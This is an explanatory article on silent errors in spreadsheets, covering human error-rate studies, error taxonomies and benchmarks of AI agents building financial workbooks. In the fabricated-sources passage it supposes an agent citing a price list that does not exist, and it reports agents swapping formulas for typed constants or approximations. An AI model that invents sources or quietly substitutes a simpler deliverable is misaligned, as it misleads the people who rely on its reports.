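# Silent errors in spreadsheets and documents produced by AI agents, and how to check for them

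## Silent errors, and how a workbook can hide one

A spreadsheet is a grid of cells. Some cells hold numbers, and others hold formulas that calculate from those numbers. Companies use spreadsheets to value businesses, plan budgets and run payrolls. Until recently, people wrote nearly all the formulas, but AI agents now do some of that work. An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. If asked for a sales forecast, for example, it reads the source files, writes the formulas, formats the sheets and returns a workbook, which is the deliverable.

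A silent error is a fault in a finished file that triggers no error message and leaves a plausible result. The file opens, calculates and looks finished, whereas some other mistakes show at once because a cell displays an error code or the file will not open.

People made such errors long before agents did. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) describes how a tax accountant at Fidelity's Magellan fund left out the minus sign when entering a $1.3 billion net capital loss in January 1995. This turned the loss into a gain and changed the estimated payout to shareholders by about $2.6 billion, and the fund had to withdraw a dividend it had already promised. Because the fund was so large, a gain of that size presumably didn't look wrong.

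### The sales workbook

Take a company that sells 100 units a month at $10 each. Its workbook has two sheets. The first, named Sales, looks like this:

| Row | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month | Units | Price | Revenue |
| 2 | January | 100 | $10 | =B2*C2, showing 1,000 |
| 3 | February | 100 | $10 | =B3*C3, showing 1,000 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 13 | December | 100 | $10 | =B13*C13, showing 1,000 |
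| 14 | Total | | | =SUM(D2:D13), showing 12,000 |

The second sheet, Summary, is the one the managers read. It has the label "Annual revenue" next to the formula =Sales!D14, which shows 12,000.

For a formula cell such as D14, the file stores the text of the formula and a cached value, which is the result from the last time a program calculated the formula, according to Microsoft's *Working with Formulas*, a guide for programmers. Apache POI's *Formula Evaluation*, the manual of a code library for Office files, explains that the cached value lets a program display the sheet or read its results without recalculating everything. The cell also has a number format, which changes only the display, so a stored 12000 can appear as 12,000, as $12,000.00 or, in thousands, as 12. A cell without a formula, such as B2, holds only a typed or pasted entry and its format. A number typed where a formula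 should calculate it is called a hardcoded value. Somebody who looks at D14 sees only a formatted result, and has to click on the cell to see where it came from.

The cell addresses in a formula are called references, and they are relative by default. The formula in D2, =B2*C2, points to the two cells on its left, so copying it down one row changes it to =B3*C3. This lets one formula fill a whole column. Dollar signs make a reference absolute. In Microsoft's *Switch between relative, absolute, and mixed references*, copying =B4*C4 from D4 to D5 changes it to =B5*C5, while =$B$4*$C$4 stays the same. A single dollar sign fixes only the column or only the row.

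Copying a formula can easily introduce an error. Suppose the company kept its price in one cell, F1, and somebody wrote =B2*F1 in D2 and copied it down. February's formula would then multiply by F2 instead of F1. If F2 is empty, February's revenue will be zero, and somebody will probably notice. If F2 holds last year's price of $9, February's revenue will be $900, and the error may go unnoticed.

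References can also point to other sheets, as in =Sales!D14, and even to other files. Microsoft's *Excel Recalculation* explains that when a user changes a cell, Excel marks every cell that depends on it, directly or indirectly, as "dirty" and needing recalculation. If March's units change from 100 to 150, D4 becomes 1,500, and D14 and the total on the Summary sheet both become 12,500. Excel does this automatically unless the user has switched to manual calculation. In that mode, according to Microsoft's *Change formula recalculation, iteration, or precision in Excel*, Excel doesn't recalculate formulas until the user requests it, for instance by pressing F9, and meanwhile the sheet can show new inputs above an old total. The same mismatch can occur when a program other than Excel edits the file. If it writes 150 into B4 and leaves the cached 12,000 in D14, any script that reads cached values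 will report 12,000 until something recalculates the workbook.

Hidden sheets can contribute to these errors too. Microsoft distinguishes a hidden sheet, which a user can unhide from the menu, from a "very hidden" one, which only code can unhide. If the price were on a very hidden sheet, a reviewer could see the reference in the formula but would not find the sheet in any menu. Hidden content can also do harm when every number is right. Thorne and Collins describe a 2022 British Ministry of Defence spreadsheet whose hidden rows exposed the details of roughly 18,700 Afghan applicants.

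### A sum that stops one row short

If an agent builds the sales workbook and writes =SUM(D2:D12) in D14, the total leaves out December and comes to 11,000. The Summary sheet shows the same figure.

Nothing on that sheet looks wrong. The label and format are right, the link to D14 works, and 11,000 is a plausible revenue for a year. But any figure calculated from that total will also be wrong. A forecast of 5% growth, for example, gives 11,550 instead of 12,600. A careful reader could catch the error here by multiplying 1,000 by twelve, but nobody would do the sum in their head if the monthly figures varied and there were a dozen products.

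Desktop Excel has a rule for this mistake, and it is on by default. Excel puts a small green triangle in the corner of a formula's cell if the formula's range leaves out neighbouring cells that seem to belong. But in *Excel, what’s occurrin’ 3*, an article for the accountancy body ICAEW, Hurst (2025) set up the same incomplete sum over a column of typed numbers and a column of formulas, and the triangle appeared only for the typed numbers. Column D of the sales workbook holds formulas, so D14 gets no triangle and the error is silent on both sheets.

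If the agent had typed the twelve revenues as plain numbers, D14 would show the warning. The Summary sheet would still show 11,000 without a warning, because its own formula omits nothing, so whether the error was silent would depend on where the reader was looking. Excel's browser version has no such rules, according to Microsoft's help page *Use error checking to detect errors in formulas*, which is undated and may be out of date.

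### What counts as a silent error

In this definition, a fault is a place where the file doesn't match its source data, the instructions, or the calculation its own labels describe. A cell labelled "Annual revenue" that covers only eleven months has a fault, regardless of anyone's views on accounting, because it doesn't match its label.

**Visible failures.** Excel returns an error value when it cannot complete a calculation. Microsoft's *Detect formula errors in Excel* lists them: #REF! when a formula points to a cell that no longer exists, #NAME? when somebody has misspelt a function, and #DIV/0! for division by zero. These values spread to formulas that use them, so if D14 showed #REF!, the Summary sheet would too, and the managers would send the file back.

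Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, had agents build financial models from scratch and found both obvious and silent errors. Some agents left every answer cell blank, or delivered files whose formulas turned to #NAME? on recalculation. One modelled 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 and so dropped the last coupon, which is much harder to spot than a blank cell because the schedule looks almost the same with one payment missing.

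A user can also turn a visible failure into a silent one by wrapping a lookup in the function IFERROR, as Microsoft's help page suggests, so that a search with no match gives 0 instead of #N/A. Suppose the sales workbook fetched each month's price from a list, and December was missing from it. Without IFERROR, the #N/A would carry through to the Summary sheet, but with it, December's revenue is calculated as 0 and the total is 11,000, the same wrong figure as before, again with no error message.

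Plausibility is the loosest part of the definition because it depends on who reads the result. In one of the tasks that Poeltl and colleagues set, an agent let the share of customers using a product grow past 100%, and its estimate of the market came out about fifty times too large. Anyone who looks at the share will see the problem, but someone who reads only the market estimate, for an industry they do not know, may not. In another task, the agent has to value a company on 20 July 2027. Excel's net present value function, used in the obvious way, gives the value on 31 December 2026, so the answer lacks 201 days of growth and still looks reasonable. A result should count as plausible if the person who receives the deliverable, knowing what they normally know, would have no reason to look further.

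Research on the online services that agents call for data uses much the same idea. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) defines a silent failure as a response that carries a success status but does not answer the request. *SilentProbe* (2026) gives two examples from a commercial people-search service. An unrecognised job title returned zero people, which might make a careful user suspicious. A badly formatted limit on company size returned 160,884 records, because the service had ignored the limit and reported success. If an agent pastes those records into a workbook, the workbook has a silent error before anyone has written a formula. The problem is not limited to numbers. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) report that models "silently corrupt" documents of many kinds over long editing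 jobs.

**Disputed choices.** If customers always pay a month late, an accountant who counts revenue when the cash arrives would also report 11,000 for the company's first year of trading. This matches the faulty sum, but it is not an error if the instructions left the method open and the figure is labelled accurately. If the instructions specify a method, using a different one is an error. For example, one agent tested by Poeltl and colleagues used simple interest when the task called for the Canadian compound method. One way to tell an error from a disputed choice is to ask whether the builder, shown the cell, would correct it or defend it.

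The best-known real case is a spreadsheet behind a 2010 paper on public debt and growth by the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which governments cited in support of austerity. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) recalculated the results in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* For countries with debt above 90% of GDP, they found average growth of 2.2% a year, where the original paper had −0.1%. Part of the difference came from a formula that averaged rows 30 to 44 when the data ran to row 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Reinhart and Rogoff (2013), in *Errata*, thanked their critics and corrected the error. Rogoff (2013) again conceded the coding error but accused the critics of misrepresentation and selective omission on much of the rest.

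The critics themselves attributed 0.3 percentage points of the 2.3-point gap to the short range. Most of the rest came from choices about which years to include and how much weight to give each country, and the two sides continued to disagree about those. Someone checking the formulas could have resolved the range error in a minute, but not the dispute over weighting, which is about economics.

**Fabricated sources.** An agent that cannot find the unit price might write "$10, per the 2025 price list" when no such list exists. Every formula in the workbook can then be correct while the total depends on an invented price. Copying $9 from a real list as $10 is a different failure. It is a silent error, because a reviewer can see the discrepancy by comparing the file with its source. An invented list can't be compared with anything, so the only test is to look for the list. People have also fabricated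 spreadsheet data. Thorne and Collins recount how quality-control workers at the Sellafield nuclear plant copied completed inspection spreadsheets and changed the lot numbers. Each sheet looked legitimate on its own, and the fraud was discovered only when an inspector noticed that successive lots had suspiciously similar data. Thorne and Collins classify such cases separately from formula and entry errors.

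**Correct total typed over a formula.** Suppose the agent adds up the months correctly but types 12000 into D14 in place of the formula. The number is right today, but typing it is an error if anyone means to use the workbook again. If someone raises March to 150 units, the total should become 12,500, but D14 will stay at 12,000. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026), a study of agents editing office files, describes a case in which the values were correct but the person running the test reported that the agent had replaced an AVERAGE formula with a constant. Wu and Wu treat the link to the source data as something the agent had a duty to preserve, along with the displayed value. Such an error fits the definition of a silent error, which requires only that the result be plausible, as a correct result is. If the user had asked for a frozen copy of the figures, typing them would have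 been the right thing to do.

Rounding sometimes makes a correct spreadsheet look wrong. In Microsoft's example, two cells each hold 10.005 and display $10.01, but their sum displays $20.01 because Excel adds the stored values, not the displayed ones.

The reverse case is harder. Suppose the Summary sheet shows revenue in thousands, and a formula wrongly adds a $300 delivery charge. The cell stores 12,300 but displays 12, as it would if the formula were right. This is still a silent error, because the formula doesn't calculate what its label describes, and any later formula that uses the cell will use 12,300. If the group adds up forty regional workbooks with the same mistake, its revenue will be $12,000 too high, which is as much as one region's revenue for the year. The cause determines whether something is an error, even when it is too small to matter, as is often the case.

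### How agents reach a file, and how researchers score them

The harness is the software that runs the model's steps and gives the agent access to the workbook. One common way to provide that access is a code library. The agent writes a short program that opens the file, changes cells and saves it, and Excel may never run. If it doesn't, no green triangles appear, and nothing updates the cached values unless the agent arranges for it. Another way is an add-in, a panel inside Excel, so Excel calculates as the agent works. Some agents use the screen instead. They receive pictures of it, move the mouse and type, so they see roughly what a person sees and can't see a formula until they select its cell. Poeltl and colleagues ran the same models through code tools, Excel add-ins and the vendors' own web pages, and found that the harness affected the overall quality of the workbooks much more than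 the accuracy of the numbers.

Findings like that come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored the same way for every agent. Poeltl and colleagues built one with 101 tasks. For each task, the agent gets a starting workbook with instructions, assumptions and questions, and the researchers withhold a reference workbook containing an expert's completed solution. The grader, which does the scoring, can be a program, a model or a person. In this benchmark, fixed rules score 20 of the 129 criteria, including whether the agent's answers match the correct ones, and a language model judges the other 109, such as whether the row labels are clear.

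Wu and Wu's benchmark tests editing, so its grader also checks the content that should not have changed. In one task, the workbook gives California's electricity total for January as 20,705,477 megawatt-hours, but the figure in the records is 20,075,477. Two digits are swapped, and both figures look plausible. The agent must correct the workbook, the chart in the slides and the conclusions. The grader checks all three, along with the other states and months, which the agent was not asked to change.

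Which silent errors a grader can find depends on what it checks. In the sales workbook, a grader that only tested whether the file opens would pass the sum that stops at D12. A grader that compared the Summary figure with 12,000 would fail that sum, but would pass the total that was typed in instead of calculated.

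## How often people make errors in spreadsheets

An agent that gets 2% of its formulas wrong may be more or less accurate than the person it replaces. Researchers have been measuring the human error rate since the 1980s, both by having people build small spreadsheet models with known answers in a laboratory and by auditing workbooks that companies already use.

### Building a model from a written problem

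Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii ran many of the laboratory experiments. In one of his problems, printed in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008), participants prepare a bid to build a wall 20 feet long, 6 feet tall and 2 feet thick. Two workers each work three eight-hour days at $10 an hour, and fringe benefits add 20% to the wages. Lava rock costs $3 per cubic foot and brick costs $2. Participants add 30% to the cost for profit.

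The wages come to 2 × 3 × 8 × $10 = $480, or $576 with benefits. The wall needs 240 cubic feet of lava rock, which costs $720, so the total cost is $1,296 and the bid is $1,684.80. Someone who forgets that the crew has two members will bid $1,310.40, which also looks reasonable.

In *Hitting the Wall*, Panko used an easy problem because critics could say that earlier experiments had used tasks that were too hard or needed specialist knowledge. Even so, 38% of the spreadsheet models built by 72 business students contained an error. The models averaged 0.4 errors each, and their cell error rate, the share of cells that contained an error, was only 1.7%.

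A harder problem produced far more errors. Panko asked 80 students to build a two-year income statement for a company whose prices, wages and material costs change in the second year. Of the 35 students who worked alone, 86% got it wrong, with a cell error rate of 4.6%. The other 45 worked in groups of three, and only four of their fifteen workbooks were wrong, with a cell error rate of 1.0%.

Panko's review *Spreadsheet Errors* (2000) covers experiments in which 998 participants built 1,170 workbooks. About half (51%) contained errors, although most of the models had only 25 to 50 cells. Most of the cell error rates for finished models were between 1% and 6%. One study in the review reports 21%, but it counted errors before participants had a chance to correct them. Panko's later paper, *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016), gives an average cell error rate of 3.9% across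 14 experiments with 967 people working alone.

Most of these participants were students, but experienced spreadsheet builders also make errors. When Panko and Sprague gave the wall problem to MBA students with at least 250 hours of spreadsheet experience, their cell error rate was 1.1%, about half that of less experienced students. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the experienced group had only 17 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Brown and Gould (1987) tested nine highly experienced builders, each of whom made three workbooks. All nine made at least one error, and 63% of the workbooks were wrong.

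### From one formula to a whole workbook

A cell error rate of 1% or 2% sounds low, but a workbook gives its builder many chances to go wrong. Let *e* be the cell error rate and *n* the number of distinct formulas. The chance that any one formula is right is 1 − *e*. If errors in different formulas are independent, the chance that all of them are right is (1 − *e*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one error is:

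1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

With 100 formulas and a cell error rate of 1%, the chance that every formula is right is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one error is about 63%. At a cell error rate of 2%, that chance rises to 87%. To keep it below 5%, the builder could make no more than about one error in 2,000 formulas.

People tend to greatly underestimate the chance that a workbook contains an error. In *Thinking is Bad* (2008), Panko writes that many people, told that 5% of formulas are wrong, put that chance at 15% or 20%. At a 5% error rate, a workbook with just ten formulas has a 40% chance of containing at least one error.

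**Copied formulas.** The number *n* counts a formula once, however many times the builder copies it. The sales workbook has fourteen formulas: twelve monthly revenues, a total and a link on the Summary sheet. The builder wrote only three of them and copied the first one down the column. The twelve revenue formulas are normally all correct or all wrong, because eleven are copies of =B2*C2. At a 2% error rate, three formulas give a 6% chance of at least one error, whereas fourteen written separately would give 25%. Copying can also introduce errors, for example when a reference to the price lacks its dollar signs, so each act of copying adds a small risk.

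The formula assumes that errors in different cells are independent, which can't be quite true. A builder who misunderstands the problem may repeat the same mistake in five formulas, and some people are more careful than others. Both effects concentrate the errors in fewer workbooks. Suppose half of all builders never make an error and the other half get 2% of formulas wrong. The average error rate is 1%, but with 100 formulas each, only about 43% of the workbooks will contain an error, compared with the 63% the formula gives.

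The wall problem allows a rough test, because its model solution has 25 cells. Here is what the formula predicts for the three groups that Panko and Sprague tested:

| Group | Models | Cell error rate | Predicted share with an error | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 102 | 2.2% | 43% | 35% |
| MBA students with little experience | 26 | 2.1% | 41% | 35% |
| MBA students with much experience | 17 | 1.1% | 24% | 24% |

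The predictions are a little high for two of the groups, which is the effect clustering would have. For the 72 students in *Hitting the Wall*, the formula gives 35% and the actual share was 38%, so the formula is close for small models that students build in one sitting.

### Audits of workbooks in use

Company workbooks are usually much larger, and nobody has a list of their errors, so an auditor has to look for them and will miss some.

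Panko's 2000 review lists seven such audits, which together found errors in 24% of 367 workbooks. The rate was much higher in the later audits, which found errors in 91% of the 54 workbooks examined from 1997 onwards. In 1997, the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand found that 91% of 23 workbooks were off by at least 5%, and KPMG, another accounting firm, found "major errors" in 91% of 22 workbooks. Butler's 1992 audit of British tax returns supplied 273 of the 367 workbooks and found errors in 11% of them, but it reported only errors large enough to require an extra tax payment.

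By 2005, Panko's list of the more recent audits had grown to 88 workbooks. People still repeat its findings that 94% of workbooks contain errors and that the average cell error rate is 5.2%.

Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, looked up the studies behind these figures and found the second one weak. Only 43 of the workbooks had a cell error rate, and 30 of those came from Lawrence and Lee, who reported on reviews of models for financing large projects. Their 6.9% was the share of formulas that a reviewer raised an issue about on first reading. The builders then revised each model six times on average before it was complete, so the figure doesn't describe finished workbooks, and some of the issues may not have been errors. Without these 30 workbooks, the average falls to 1.3% and covers only 13 workbooks. Panko seems to have accepted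 the point, since his 2016 table still includes the 30 workbooks but gives no cell error rate for them.

Powell and his colleagues then did their own audit, which they describe in *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2009). They collected 50 workbooks from companies, a bank, a college, a state agency and several websites, and asked contributors for important ones that had been in use for some time. The auditors were students and recent graduates with about ten hours of training. They ran two checking programs on each workbook, reviewed the formulas the programs had not led them to, and changed some inputs to see how the results responded.

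The 50 workbooks held 270,722 formulas. The auditors found errors in 47 workbooks (94%) and in 1.79% of the formulas. When they counted only errors that gave a wrong result, the figures fell to 43 workbooks (86%) and 0.87% of the formulas.

These cell error rates count every copy of a formula, so a formula copied down 200 rows counts as 200 formulas, and as 200 errors if it is wrong. The audit found 483 separate errors, which affected about ten cells each on average. The 0.87% is therefore not the *e* in the formula above, and the rate for distinct formulas could be higher or lower.

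The audit also shows that the independence assumption fails. It found 281 separate errors that produced wrong results, an average of 5.6 per workbook. If they had been scattered at random over workbooks of equal size, fewer than one workbook in 200 would have had none, but seven of the 50 had none. Differences in size explain some of this, but hardly all of it, because the cell error rates ranged from zero to 17%. The average rate is therefore a poor predictor of the rate in any particular workbook.

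### Why the definition changes the rate

If the builder of the sales workbook writes =B2*10 for January instead of =B2*C2, the revenue is right only while the price stays at $10. Powell and colleagues counted such formulas as errors in their broad figure but usually left them out of the narrow one, classing them as poor practice. Panko also separates "qualitative" errors like this one from errors that make a number wrong now. The broad figure is closer to the idea of a silent error, because that idea also covers typed numbers that are right only for now.

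The choice of how to count errors matters a lot, as shown by three audits that each counted the errors in their workbooks in two ways. In one, Davies and Ikin examined 19 workbooks in 1987. In another, Clermont and colleagues examined three large workbooks from an industrial firm in 2002.

| Audit | Broad count | Narrow count |
|---|---|---|
| Davies and Ikin | 74% of workbooks had some fault | 21% had a major error |
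| Clermont and colleagues | 3.0% of cells had some fault | 0.4% had a wrong value |
| Powell and colleagues | 1.79% of formulas had some fault | 0.87% gave a wrong result |

The 5.2% average used the broad count for Clermont and colleagues and only "issues" for Lawrence and Lee, so it mixed several definitions.

Even classifying an error as a "wrong result" takes judgement. Powell and colleagues describe a workbook that listed inflation as 4% among its inputs while a formula used 3.5%. They classed this as a wrong result, although 3.5% may have been the correct rate. They had first tried to have the auditors label poor practices directly, but gave up because no two auditors could agree on them.

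### Is the rate the same everywhere?

Panko argues that people make errors in spreadsheets at about the same rate as in other mental work of similar difficulty. His 2016 paper compares the 3.9% error rate from the laboratory with four large collections of computer programs, where inspectors found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of the lines. If he is right, nearly every large workbook contains errors, and building workbooks more carefully won't change that much. Finished software is better because it is tested after it is written, but spreadsheets are rarely tested.

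He argues that Powell and colleagues found low rates because they didn't look for long enough. Their auditors spent an average of 3.25 hours on each workbook, whereas the inspections that found cell error rates of 1.2% to 2.5% each took about a week of one person's time. The average workbook in the sample had about 5,400 formulas, so the auditors had roughly two seconds per formula, though copied formulas need little attention. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) adds that the auditors simply received the files. Powell and colleagues write that they almost certainly underestimated the true rates. They accepted a suspicious formula unless they were sure it was wrong, and they couldn't check most of the input data.

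They disagree with Panko, arguing that laboratory error rates don't carry over to companies. In a laboratory, one person builds a model in a short time and rarely uses it again, whereas a company's workbook may have several builders and stay in use for years, during which somebody may notice a wrong total.

A second study by the same researchers, *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008), avoids part of Panko's objection because this time the builders helped. Five organisations each supplied five workbooks. Two researchers audited each workbook independently and then discussed every suspicious formula with its builder. They raised 381 issues, of which 117 turned out to be errors. Nine of the 25 workbooks had no errors, including all five from a small consulting firm, while two from another organisation had 22 and 44.

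Of the 117 errors, 47 had no effect on any result, often because the wrong cell held the same value as the right one. In the sales workbook, for example, February's revenue could mistakenly use January's price and still be correct as long as both prices were $10. The other 70 errors did change a result, usually by less than 10%, but four changed it by more than 100%, and the largest error was over $100 million. More important workbooks didn't seem to have fewer errors. A rota for doctors and nurses was nearly perfect, while a financial firm's workbooks for calculating tax liabilities in the billions were full of problems.

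The two sides agree that most workbooks in use contain at least one error. Panko's complaint about time is a good reason to think the real cell error rate is above 0.87%, but it doesn't explain the spread well, since the same research team, using the same method, found no errors at one firm and 44 in a single workbook elsewhere. His near-constant rate probably describes first drafts better than it describes workbooks that people have used and corrected.

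An agent that builds a model from written instructions is also producing a first draft, so the laboratory experiments are the fairer comparison for it, even though most participants were students.

### How sure the builders are

After the slow-cooker experiment, Panko asked the students to estimate the chance that they had made an error. Those who had worked alone estimated 18% on average, but 86% of them had made one. The groups of three estimated 13%, but 27% of their workbooks contained errors. When Panko showed one class the results and asked who thought their workbook was one of the few correct ones, well over half raised their hands. Brown and Gould's nine experienced builders were also "quite confident" in their work, on average.

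Part of the problem is that people seem to have no idea how quickly small risks add up. In a second experiment, 55 students built the wall bid and a harder version of the slow-cooker model, and Panko asked them to estimate the chance of an error in a single cell. They said 12.5%, which is far too high. Across the harder model's 42 cells, that rate would mean a 99.6% chance of at least one error in the workbook. But the students who got no warning put that chance at only 40% before they started.

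Their guesses also hardly changed with the difficulty of the task. For the wall, the unwarned students guessed 34%, close to the 40% of earlier students who had got it wrong. For the harder model, they guessed 40%, although 80% of earlier students had got it wrong. Psychologists have also found in many other tasks that confidence falls much more slowly than accuracy as the work gets harder.

Panko told about half of the students these earlier failure rates before they started. Seven of the 28 warned students got both workbooks right, compared with two of the other 27. This is encouraging, but the groups were small, and if warnings had no effect, a difference that large would still occur by chance in about one in thirteen such experiments. Three quarters of the warned students still got at least one workbook wrong.

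A tidy layout may make people trust a spreadsheet even more. Panko cites an experiment by Reithel and colleagues (1996), in which people looked at short and long spreadsheets with good or poor formatting. They trusted the long, well-formatted one most, although a longer spreadsheet has more places for an error.

Some of the builders whom Powell and colleagues interviewed already knew that a formula "wasn't quite right", but had left it alone because the answer was correct or close enough. They may have been right, but the researchers didn't test whether the workbooks were as accurate as their users needed. Research on experts in other fields suggests that people judge their own accuracy well only when they get regular, detailed feedback on their errors. Most spreadsheet builders don't get this feedback because they never test a finished workbook.

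## The kinds of error, and which ones agents make

Researchers have been sorting spreadsheet errors into kinds since the 1990s, partly because people catch some kinds far more easily than others. For example, a total can be wrong because someone hit the wrong key or because they didn't know that refunds reduce revenue.

The clearest evidence that people are less likely to notice a skipped step than a mistake in carrying one out comes from mathematics, not spreadsheets. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) describes a 1984 study in which Allwood watched students solve mathematical problems and counted 327 errors. Six in ten were errors of execution, such as miscalculations, and the students caught 83% of these as they worked. Skipped steps were only 9% of the errors, but the students caught none of them. As a result, skipped steps made up 29% of the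 errors that remained, the same share as execution errors.

### Mechanical, logic and omission errors

In 1996, Panko and his colleague Richard Halverson published a classification of errors that drew on Allwood's work. It separates quantitative errors, which make a final value wrong, from qualitative ones, such as a price typed into a formula, and divides the quantitative errors into three types.

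Mechanical errors are slips such as pointing a formula at the wrong cell or typing 10 units for January instead of 100. Logic errors are formulas that use the wrong method or express the right method wrongly. Suppose the company in the sales workbook gives every customer a 5% discount. Revenue for the year should be $12,000 × 0.95 = $11,400, but a builder who divides by 1.05 gets $11,428.57. Omission errors are things left out of the model that should be in it. Suppose instead that there is no discount, customers return 40 units, and the instructions say to deduct refunds. A workbook that leaves out the refunds would show $12,000 instead of $11,600.

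Some logic errors are obvious once somebody points them out. Lorge and Solomon called these "Eureka" errors in 1955, and Panko and Halverson kept the name. When Panko and Halverson watched students build spreadsheets in groups, they saw that a member who warned about certain other errors was often ignored. They called these "Cassandra" errors, after the prophet nobody believed. Groups were very good at removing Eureka errors but very poor at removing Cassandra errors. The discount error could easily be a Cassandra error, since dividing by 1.05 sounds reasonable and the two answers differ by less than $30.

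The two researchers tested the classification by sorting the students' errors separately. They found the same 209 quantitative errors and disagreed about the type of only one, made by three students who added expenses to revenue instead of subtracting them. One researcher called it a logic error and the other a mechanical one, and after discussion they settled on mechanical. This agreement is impressive, although they had written the definitions themselves. The disagreement is hard to resolve from the file because a plus sign looks the same whether the builder hit the wrong key or misunderstood what income is.

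### Mistakes, slips and lapses

The psychologists James Reason and Donald Norman classified human errors by where they begin. In a mistake, the plan is wrong, however well the person carries it out. In a slip, the plan is right but the person does the wrong thing, such as typing the wrong number or clicking the wrong cell. In a lapse, the plan is right but the person's memory fails.

Panko adopted these terms in 2008 because his category of mechanical errors had combined slips and lapses. He reanalysed the errors 82 people had made when each built a forecast income statement. Mechanical errors made up 41% of the total, logic errors 28% and omissions 21% (the published shares add up to only 90%). The mechanical errors consisted of slips (19% of all errors) and lapses (22%). Many of the lapses happened while people were reading the unit costs of labour and materials for two years, which was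 probably too many numbers to hold in mind. Typing errors seem to matter less than one might expect, and Panko noted in an earlier review that people rarely mistype a number.

Omission also proved too narrow a class, so in *Thinking is Bad* Panko replaced it with "modeling errors", meaning any errors in the model's overall design, including omissions.

### Rajalingham's classification

*Classification of Spreadsheet Errors* (Rajalingham, Chadwick and Knight, 2008), first presented in 2000, arranges errors in a tree with many more branches. *Asheetoxy* (2018) treats revised versions of this tree and of Panko and Halverson's scheme as the two most significant classifications.

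The tree divides quantitative errors into accidents and errors of reasoning. Accidents are divided by who caused them: the developer who built the model, the person who enters the data, or the person who interprets the results. Each can omit, alter or duplicate something. Errors of reasoning concern either the subject matter, including its mathematics, or the spreadsheet program. Rajalingham and colleagues give an example of an error about the program from a survey of students. Asked to fill in a column headed "Average Wage", over 80% of the students used the AVERAGE function on the two cells to the left. This gave them the average of basic pay and overtime, when they should have divided total wages by the number of staff.

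Here is how some variants of the sales workbook fit the three schemes:

| Error | Panko and Halverson | Reason and Norman | Rajalingham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units typed for January instead of 100 | Mechanical | Slip | Accident in data entry |
| $9 entered because the builder misremembered the $10 price | Mechanical | Lapse | Accident in data entry |
| 5% discount calculated by dividing by 1.05 | Logic | Mistake | Reasoning about the mathematics |
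| Price reference copied without its dollar signs | Logic or mechanical | Mistake, slip or lapse | Reasoning about the program |
| Refunds left out | Omission | Mistake or lapse | Accidental omission, or reasoning about the subject |
| Total written as =SUM(D2:D12) | Mechanical, logic or omission | Mistake, slip or lapse | Accident by the developer or in data entry |
| January's revenue written as =B2*10 | Qualitative | Mistake or lapse | Qualitative, or accidental duplication |

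The total that leaves out December could belong to almost any category of error, because the formula in the file is the same whatever the cause. It is a slip if the builder dragged the selection one row short, a lapse if they wrote the total in November and forgot to extend it, and a mistake if they thought the company's year ended in November. Rajalingham and colleagues give a similar example, in which a user adds data in row 100 below a total that stops at row 99, and they treat it as an accident in data entry. If the total had been one row short from the start, the developer would have caused the error.

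The typed price fits two branches of Rajalingham's tree. The paper lists a number typed into a formula as a qualitative flaw because it makes the model hard to maintain. But when a growth rate is typed into one formula and another formula reads it from an input cell, the paper classes this as accidental duplication, which is a quantitative error. Rajalingham later tried a tree with only two choices at each step because errors kept fitting in more than one place. *Does an awareness of differing types of spreadsheet errors aid end-users* (2008) notes the same problem with Panko and Halverson's types.

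An agent's errors are easier to trace than a person's in one respect, because the harness can log its commands and messages. A researcher can often see whether the agent read the right sheet before it wrote a formula. The terms for human error fit agents only loosely. An agent that writes code doesn't drag a selection with a mouse, so it can't stop one row short that way, but it can still write 12 instead of 13 as the last row, and it's unclear whether that is a slip or a lapse. The broader distinction between a wrong plan and a badly executed one fits agents much better.

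### Why agents' financial models come out wrong

MBABench-2.0, a benchmark by Poeltl and colleagues, has 101 tasks written by finance experts. About half are rated Medium-Hard or Hard, and the longest would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours. The researchers tested eight models, each in up to four kinds of harness, for a total of about 20 agents.

To pass a task, an agent has to answer every question correctly and break no more than eight of the other criteria. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the coding tool Codex, passed only 16% of the tasks. A workbook can fail even if its numbers are right, because most of the criteria concern things like layout, documentation and how easily somebody could change the spreadsheet model. The top agents got the numbers right on most Easy tasks. The best agent got them right 59% of the time on tasks rated Medium or harder, and 45%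 of the time on Hard tasks alone.

The DayMonthYear task asks for a company's financial statements for each of 3,653 days, a valuation of the company and answers to 130 questions. The individual steps are fairly simple. If a cost averages $100 a day but the company pays it only on weekdays, the agent has to enter $140 for each weekday. An agent that enters $100 gets $500 a week instead of $700, and the error continues through ten years of balances. Only one agent, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in the Claude Cowork app, answered all 130 questions correctly. One question asked for the cash-flow movement in shareholders' capital, which was 26.4 million, but seven agents gave the balance, 933.6 million. Another agent, Kimi K3, replaced the daily model with a monthly approximation.

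Poeltl and colleagues examined every attempt that had a wrong, missing or hardcoded answer and sorted the failures by cause. The last column of the table below gives the closest type of human error.

| Cause | Share of failed attempts | Example | Nearest human class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading the instructions | 44% | Paying a full month's salary twice a month | Mistake or lapse |
| Lack of professional judgement | 28% | Repaying debt only from cash while a credit line sat unused | Logic error about the subject |
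| Delivery or technical failure | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank | None, or an error about the program |
| Implementation error | 11% | Recording a payroll tax payment as money coming in | Mechanical or logic error |
| Missing sense check | 2% | Letting a share of customers grow past 100% | None |

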